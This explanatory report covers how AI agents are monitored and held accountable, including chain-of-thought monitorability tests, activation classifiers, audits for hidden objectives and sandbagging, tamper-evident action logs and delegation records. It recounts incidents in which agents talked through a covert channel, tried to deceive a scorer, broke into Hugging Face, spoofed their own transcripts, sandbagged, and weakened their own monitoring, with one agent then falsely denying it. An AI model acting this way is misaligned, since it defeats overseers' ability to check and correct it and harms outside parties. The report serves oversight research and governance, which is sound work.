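These scores are a useful baseline for 2025 models, and a sharp fall in a later model would be a clear warning. They don't show how often a monitor would catch misconduct, since the tasks were exam questions that gave models no incentive to hide anything. The rater may also fill in a missing step without detecting the gap, and a more capable rater can fill in more. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models to raise the scores, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

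### Testing whether a monitor gets the right answer

OpenAI measures monitorability more directly. One model does a task, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, and researchers compare its answer with the truth. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of these tests in April 2026. They come in three types:

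- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, they choose a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, they ask whether the result has some property, for example whether the model made a coding test pass by cheating.

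*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0.

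Intervention tests need a correction because a hint doesn't cause every answer that agrees with it. Suppose a model passes a check on 20% of attempts without a hint and 60% with one. About 20 of every 60 passes with the hint would have happened anyway, so the hint accounts for roughly two-thirds of them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share of passes that the monitor attributes to the hint by the share that the hint accounts for, and caps the result at 1. In this example, a monitor that attributes half of the passes to the hint scores 0.75.

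Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of those runs to decide whether the hint has a real effect and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. In one earlier test, a model had largely stopped responding to the hint, which left too little effect to measure. The older method made it look as if the model had become harder to monitor as training went on.

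Longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so a model that writes less may score worse on monitorability for that reason alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore compares its model with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths.

### The objection that written reasoning is often unfaithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Experiments have repeatedly found that chains of thought may be unfaithful. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with flawed scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six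 settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

The main reply is that a monitor needs to see only the reasoning that a dangerous task requires. A model can use a hint to choose between four answers without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about what it would write down in a task that takes thousands of dependent steps. Guan and colleagues add that missing steps can be harmless. If a model does a long multiplication and never writes that 2 × 2 = 4, its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the work.

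The reply is persuasive for long, difficult plans but doesn't address harmful acts that are easy. The maintenance agent could email the customer database to a stranger with one tool call and hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without it. The reply also becomes less persuasive as models learn to do harder work in a single pass.

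### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is now happening. AISI gave the model competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. It then estimated how long people take to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be inflated if some of the problems were in its training data. Even so, a several-fold increase would greatly widen the range of tasks that a model can do without leaving written evidence.

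In OpenAI's ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a separate, plausible reason for them.

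Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to interpret than Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint it had used, and partly a result of the monitor misjudging Sol. A monitor that could read everything still did worse on Astra overall.

OpenAI also tested what Astra could do when told to avoid detection. In one test, the model was told to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. When OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage company software in a simulation, a sensitive monitor that could read the whole run, including the tool calls, caught almost all of the sabotage. This is a strong reason to monitor the actions of an agent with tools as well as its reasoning.

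Another test bears on the argument from necessity. OpenAI gave the models a programming job and a secret mathematics problem that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor with the full record detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary text, and that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls this conclusion unjustified. The experiment does support it for problems of this kind but can't rule out an ability that the testers failed to bring out.

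Astra also has much more control over what its chain of thought looks like. Researchers measure this by giving the model an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and checking whether it complies. In March 2026, OpenAI published an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

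Greater control is a warning sign, but it doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitoring test.

The cause of Astra's change is unclear. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more reasoning internally. That would fit the fourth warning from Korbak and colleagues. But OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought. It also found that control increased together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

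OpenAI still released the model, mainly because Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than Sol did. The company acknowledged that if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further, predicting that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

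### How an activation classifier works

One such method reads the model's internal activity. An activation classifier is a small detector that does this for one specified kind of conduct. Suppose a developer wants to detect an agent using a password that nobody gave it. In the simplest version, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Collect a few thousand runs in which a model does this and a few thousand in which it works normally, and label them.
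2. Run the model on these texts and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each token. They form a list, h, that may be several thousand numbers long.
3. Train the classifier, which has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Software adjusts the weights w and the constant until p is high for the misconduct and low for normal work. The model itself doesn't change.
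4. Test the classifier on runs it has not seen, including new varieties of the misconduct, and choose the probability at which it will raise a flag.
5. Connect it to the live model, so that it calculates p for each new token.

For a toy model with three activations, suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 62%. If the developer has set the threshold at 90%, the classifier does not trigger.

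Running a classifier on a model's activations adds little computation because the model has already computed them. With 5,000 activations, the classifier adds about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions. It can also work when the model writes no reasoning.

The classifier's main weakness is that it learns whatever separates the bad examples from the normal ones. If every bad run in the training set mentions passwords and no normal run does, the classifier may just detect passwords and flag an engineer's routine login. It may also miss misconduct unlike anything in its examples. This is why step 4 matters, but the developer can only test for kinds of misconduct that somebody has thought of.

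### Tracing features and circuits

A classifier can flag something that resembles misconduct without showing what the model is doing. To find out, researchers try to break the model's internal activity into meaningful parts. A single activation rarely corresponds to one idea, so they look for patterns across many activations, called features, that do.

A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns:

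h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total of the f values. The penalty pushes most f values to zero, so the network rebuilds each token's list from only a few patterns. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give the pattern a label, such as "Texas". To check the label, they can strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

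A circuit is a chain of features that influence one another. To trace one, researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, discard the weak connections, and test the rest by intervening. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active before those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The model had evidently worked out the state before the city, although it never wrote the state down.

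They also found a case where the model wrongly described its own reasoning. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Internally, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

Circuit tracing gives more direct evidence than a chain of thought, but it takes much more work and often fails. The Anthropic team obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious case than to monitoring an agent that makes 20 changes a second.

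### Audits for a planted flaw

In a blind audit, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. They can then check their findings against a known answer, which is seldom possible with a real model.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades models in training, even where the grading was mistaken and users would dislike the result. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

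The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are a small sample. The audit also doesn't isolate the value of inspecting internal activity, because the successful teams searched the training data and tested the model's behavior too. The data alone may have given them a large advantage.

Automated investigators have done less well on the same problem. Bricken and colleagues, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), gave the problem to AI agents that could converse with the model and examine its features but could not see its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

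Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, has been harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) reported that investigators could not reliably tell sandbagging models from simply weaker ones. Methods based on internal activity showed some promise but also raised false alarms.

Developers can reasonably use such audits to compare investigative methods, but three successes out of four don't imply a 75% chance of finding a flaw in a new model. The teams knew there was probably something to find, and a flaw that arises by accident may be nothing like the ones researchers plant.

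### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 runs of the maintenance agent is harmful. The monitor catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

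Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are true. This monitor would score a nearly perfect 0.98 on OpenAI's g-mean², yet an engineer who investigated its flags would find nothing wrong about 99 times out of 100 and might soon stop looking carefully.

For half of the flags to be true, the firm would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. It could raise the monitor's threshold, but the monitor would then miss more harmful runs. It could also pass every flagged run to a second monitor. If that monitor is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it would keep 98 of the true flags and only about 100 of the false ones. In practice, two monitors often make the same mistakes, especially if they run on similar models or read the same evidence, so the improvement would be smaller.

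The problem is worse for a detector that checks every token. If a classifier wrongly flags one token in a million, it will flag about 5% of harmless 50,000-token runs, assuming its errors are independent.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its internal coding agents shows that the final number of alerts can be manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system examined tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most severe level. If the total was 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert for every 20,000 runs. A 1% false alarm rate would have given staff about 200,000 false alarms. The low count doesn't show how much misconduct the system missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this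 check covers only misconduct that people noticed.

### OpenAI's multistage monitoring

The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 combines these kinds of evidence in stages. Activation classifiers need little computing power, so they can check every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are AI systems that use progressively more computing power. The investigators read the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who can stop the run.

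This arrangement suits the base-rate problem because the early stage can raise many false alarms if a program handles them and people see only the cases that remain. The stages also use different evidence, so they are less likely to miss the same problems than two monitors that both read the chain of thought. The weak point is the early stage, because an investigator never examines the runs it lets through.

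OpenAI first required the monitoring system for training and tests that involved tools, on models at least as capable as Sol. It then extended the requirement to all internal use of Astra with tools. When it released Astra in September, it added a similar system for customers' use of the model with tools. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

In OpenAI's test with the simulated sabotage of company software, the system sometimes failed to give Astra's actions the priority that pages the security team. It did worse at catching sandbagging. When OpenAI told models to underperform on the questions about dangerous knowledge, the system's first layer caught almost none of it. On programming tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, even when OpenAI hadn't asked the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't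 reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

A firm that rents its model can't run activation classifiers, but it can build the later stages. Simple rules could check every tool call by the maintenance agent and flag unusual ones, such as a deletion during a task that calls for merging. A second model, preferably from another developer, could then read the whole run together with any reasoning summary, and refer serious cases to an engineer. To find what the rules miss, the firm could send a random sample of unflagged runs to the second model and have the engineer check some of them by hand. But if harmful runs are as rare as 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none, so the firm would also need to plant some known failures and count how many the monitors catch.

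## Recording actions and deciding who answers for them

If a monitor flags one of the maintenance agent's runs, the engineer who investigates needs to know what the agent did, on whose instructions and with what permission. The engineer can only find this out if the firm recorded it at the time.

### What an action record contains

The firm needs a record of every tool call. This is a sample for the call that merged the accounts of the mother and daughter with the same name and address:

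| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 48,213; November 3, 2026, 14:07:22 UTC |
| Agent | maint-07, run 5521, with the exact model version |
| Delegated by | P. Okafor, engineer: "Merge duplicate customer entries" |
| Authority used | Credential 5521-W: may edit and merge entries, may not delete them, expires at 18:00 |
| Tool call and arguments | merge_customers(keep = 20417, absorb = 33906) |
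| Prior state | Snapshot 9931, with full copies of both entries, and the snapshot's hash |
| Result | Succeeded; 14 invoices moved to entry 20417 |
| Hash of record 48,212 | 7c1e…a094 |
| Hash of this record | e05b…31f7 |

The arguments appear exactly as the agent sent them, because the engineer couldn't tell from a summary such as "merged duplicates" which entries to check. The time comes from the server that carried out the call, so the engineer can put the actions of several agents in order. The firm should also record calls that fail or that a safeguard blocks, because repeated blocked calls may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around a restriction.

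Recording the prior state lets the engineer restore the two accounts, but it also puts customers' personal data in the log. The firm can keep these snapshots in a separate, encrypted store and put only a reference and a hash in the log. If a customer asks for their data to be erased, the firm can delete the snapshot without altering the log, but it then can't use the snapshot to undo the merge.

### Detecting later edits

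A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a longer text. With a good hash function, changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and it is impractical to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)

As a toy example, suppose each record in a log is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of 7 × the previous hash + the record, starting from a hash of 0. The records 12, 30 and 45 then have the hashes 12, 14 and 43. If someone changes the 30 to 31, the last two hashes become 15 and 50. An auditor who wrote down the original 43 can tell that someone has edited the log. This function is too weak for real use, because the forger could also change the 45 to 38 and get 43 again. SHA-256, a standard hash function, makes that kind of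 forgery impractical.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every later hash. The firm therefore needs to regularly send the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor the engineers can alter, such as an outside auditor's server. If the firm sends a hash once a minute and the agent makes 20 changes a second, up to 1,200 recent records are unprotected at any time.

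A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when it was written. If the maintenance agent could write to the log, it could add a false entry, and the chain would protect that entry like any other. The software that carries out the tool calls should write the records instead, on a machine the agent can't reach, and should be able to add records but not change them.

Because the agent can deploy code, the firm also has to block it from changing the logging software. The firm can check the log against a separate record, such as the database's own list of changes. If the database lists 500 merges and the log lists 480, someone needs to identify the 20 missing from the log.

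### Agent identifiers and chains of delegation

An agent identifier distinguishes one running agent from every other. The model's name can't do this, because hundreds of agents may run the same model. The firm can issue an identifier at the start of each run, along with a credential that only that agent holds and that expires when the run ends.

A chain of delegation shows how authority passed from a person to the agent that acted. Suppose Okafor launches maint-07, which creates a helper, maint-07-3, to search for duplicates. The record of the helper's actions should name all three and give the task, permissions and expiry time at each step. No agent should be able to pass on more authority than it has. If the helper received read-only access but later merges two accounts, the engineer knows it got the extra permission somewhere else.

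Shared credentials can hide which agent took an action. If ten agents all log in to a database as "maintenance", the database may record a thousand faulty merges without showing which agent made them. The firm then has to suspend all ten, and may not be able to tell which engineer's instruction caused the problem. Actions are also hard to trace if agents can create helpers without registering them, because the chain of delegation ends at an agent nobody knows about.

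Digital signatures can help trace a message to the agent that sent it. The agent signs the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature only proves that the message came from whoever holds the private key, so the firm still has to record which agent received the key and who launched that agent.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

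OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But they all got software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and they discovered they could leave messages there in directory names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

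The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

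The agents' use of shared and exposed credentials made the attack hard to attribute. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single Artifactory credential, which agents used in June to obtain administrator rights. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads in early July, but the agents then found another flaw. They entered Hugging Face with credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, so a log of account names would have pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

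Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes using AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The connection between OpenAI's agents and the attack emerged on July 20, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had only part of the evidence, so they had to compare their findings to identify the attacker.

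### What METR could reconstruct

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. METR used these to establish which models took part, how the attack developed and why agents joined it. It attributed about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

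To check how complete the records were, METR picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had the transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they captured only a little over 90% of that activity. Some gaps appeared when the agents' containers (the closed environments they ran in) reset and erased recent history.

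The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly recover them all, so METR had to estimate them. METR never learned why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. It also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board on July 19, when they had administrator access and OpenAI hadn't yet made the copy.

Some transcripts were false because the agents had learned to break out of their containers and replace part of the system that ran their tool calls. A transcript could then show one command when the agent had run another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small, obvious experiment, but more skilful spoofing would have been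 harder to detect.

The OpenAI report, by contrast, states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR believed it had the same kind of transcript that a grader would have used. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither resolves the discrepancy, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publishing its own. An independent log from the machines that ran the commands could help settle the question.

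The agents' names were also unreliable, because the agents had chosen them and anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13 one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published keys and began signing messages. Readers could then check whether two messages came from the same key holder, but nobody outside the group had confirmed who held each key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

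The chain of delegation was also unclear. OpenAI had given the agents their tasks, but one agent, acting as a coordinator, then sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed work on. In a sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents may have taken these requests as instructions, so the original task alone doesn't explain what they did.

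METR's biggest practical problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so it relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. One described a deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

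OpenAI also limited the investigation. The agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behavior, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the unexplained redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. It also acknowledged that, while editing, it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

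According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misconduct to its causes in training and test whether the developer's remedies address them. That could take weeks or months. For now, the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This explanation is plausible, and more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

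### Who answers, to whom and for what

Even perfect records of the break-in wouldn't have determined who should answer for it. Kroll points out that anyone who demands accountability has to specify who answers, to whom and for what. For the faulty merge, the arrangement might look like this:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | The head of engineering | The instruction and the permissions requested | Loss of the right to launch agents |
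| The head of engineering | The directors | The decision to grant write access, and the checks on the log | A poor review or dismissal |
| The firm | The two customers and the privacy regulator | The exposed invoices | Compensation or a fine |
| The model's developer | The firm | Any promise in the contract about the model's conduct | A refund or the end of the contract |

Kroll gives three possible grounds for holding someone responsible: they caused the outcome, they were at fault, or they had a duty. Different grounds can apply to different people. The engineer's instruction helped cause the merge, but the engineer was at fault only if a careful person would have worded it differently. The head of engineering may have a duty to answer for it even if neither of them was careless.

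Kroll illustrates divided responsibility with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after a software error, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could all have caught the error. The inquiry spread responsibility among them, and no individual or team had to answer for it directly. Naming a responsible leader in advance avoids this if the leader has real control. For example, it would be unfair to blame an engineer for approving a bad merge if the agent requested 20 approvals a second.

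People can also disagree about who is entitled to an answer. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes accountability to those who delegated a task from accountability to those who suffered from it. The World Bank, for example, answers well to the governments that authorise it but poorly to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the maintenance firm could give its directors a full report on the merge and tell the daughter nothing.

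### Whether records can replace an explanation

Suppose nobody can say why the model treated the mother and daughter as one person. Kroll argues that people can still hold someone accountable, because they already do so with human organisations. A tax office explains its decisions by recording which rule an official applied and who reviewed the decision, which is more useful than describing the official's neurons.

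The records for an AI system include how people designed it as well as logs of what it did. The maintenance firm could keep its reasons for choosing the model, the results of its merge tests, the known weaknesses and the name of whoever approved write access. If the tests never included relatives with the same name, the directors can hold the head of engineering responsible for the omission without understanding the model's internal activity. Kroll adds that an overseer can judge particular cases even when nobody could have written a precise rule in advance.

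Records alone may not contain the answer someone needs. Lechterman's conditions for accountability include being able to give the other party the account they are owed, and he lists the opacity of AI systems as one reason this fails. The daughter may want to know why the agent chose her account and whether it will happen again. She can't learn this from the test results if the cause was an unusual feature of the model that no test covered. Kroll also accepts that it is important to understand the causes of a system's behavior where possible.

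The comparison with an office also has a weakness. An investigator can question an official, check the answers and penalise a lie. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong even when it isn't deceptive, and it is unclear what penalising a model would mean.

Kroll's argument is convincing about who should have prevented the error, because that usually depends on decisions people made and can record. It is much weaker on how to correct the model. A firm with good design records but no explanation for the error can compensate the customers and discipline a manager, but it should also withdraw the agent's permission to merge entries until it has found the cause or added a check that doesn't depend on finding it.

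### How OpenAI answered for the break-in

The Hugging Face case supports this distinction, because the most important human decisions came before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They knew agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

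On July 5, after Artifactory failed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. A clear rule about who had to stop the test would probably have helped more than better logging.

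OpenAI has since begun to write such rules. They define the kinds of conduct that staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause the work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The company's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the response.

Several organisations had to answer for some part of the incident. OpenAI answered to Hugging Face, the public and its own board. It reported the flaws in Artifactory to JFrog, the software's developer, and worked with it to test the fixes. Hugging Face, although it was the victim, apologised to its users for the disruption and advised them to replace their access tokens. The people whose credentials the agents used had made a mistake by exposing them, but that didn't make them responsible for the attack.

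### The Medicare breach and weakened monitoring

Accountability also depends on telling the affected party in time. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that the model had accessed both public and non-public files.

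Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quoted him calling it "fundamentally unacceptable". The government may also have contributed to the delay in informing the public, as emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra.

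For those 84 days, the agency didn't know that an AI agent had been inside its portal, so it couldn't take that into account in any investigation. If the maintenance agent enters another company's system, the firm should therefore notify that company as soon as it has good evidence of the entry, even if it doesn't yet know what the agent read.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said the conduct might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

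Whatever the cause, an agent's own statement can't replace a log. The cases also show why a delegation record should list specific permissions. A maintenance agent told to "fix whatever is slowing down the website" might interpret that as permission to switch off a slow monitor. Its interpretation matters much less if it never receives the credential needed to change the monitor.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

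The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require some companies to report serious incidents. Only the EU law contains a general duty to log what certain AI systems do.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and users of AI in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
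| Logs | The system must record events automatically; companies keep the logs for at least six months | Developers must document serious incidents | No general duty to log actions |
| Whom to tell | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | Usually 15 days after learning of the incident, and less for deaths or major disruption | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
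| Applies from | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them.

Neither law would clearly have required a report of the incidents described here. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The spoofed transcripts might qualify, but lawyers could dispute whether agents trying to fool an automated scorer were deceiving the developer. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the definition unless further evidence emerged.

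If a 15-day reporting limit starts at discovery, a company that takes two months to notice a breach can report it two and a half months after it happened and still comply. A reporting duty is therefore much weaker without a duty to keep and check logs.

The maintenance firm probably has no logging duty under either law, because merging customer records isn't a listed high-risk use and the firm doesn't develop the model. But if the agent exposes the personal data of people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the firm to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach. Without a record of which entries the agent accessed, the firm would struggle to say whose data was involved.

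### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can demand an explanation even where no reporting rule applies. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

In its August technical report, OpenAI had already attributed the misconduct to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It emphasised that the test had run without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later applied one of those safeguards to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

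These points could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI's customers faced less danger than the incident might imply, but also that the company could have caught the attack with methods it already had or could soon build. The warnings in May, June and early July are the strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of escape, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking another company. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

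### Whether insiders can speak to outside evaluators

Outside investigators depend on a company's staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and its questions led the company to provide a much larger set of transcripts.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni are listed first and second on the 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

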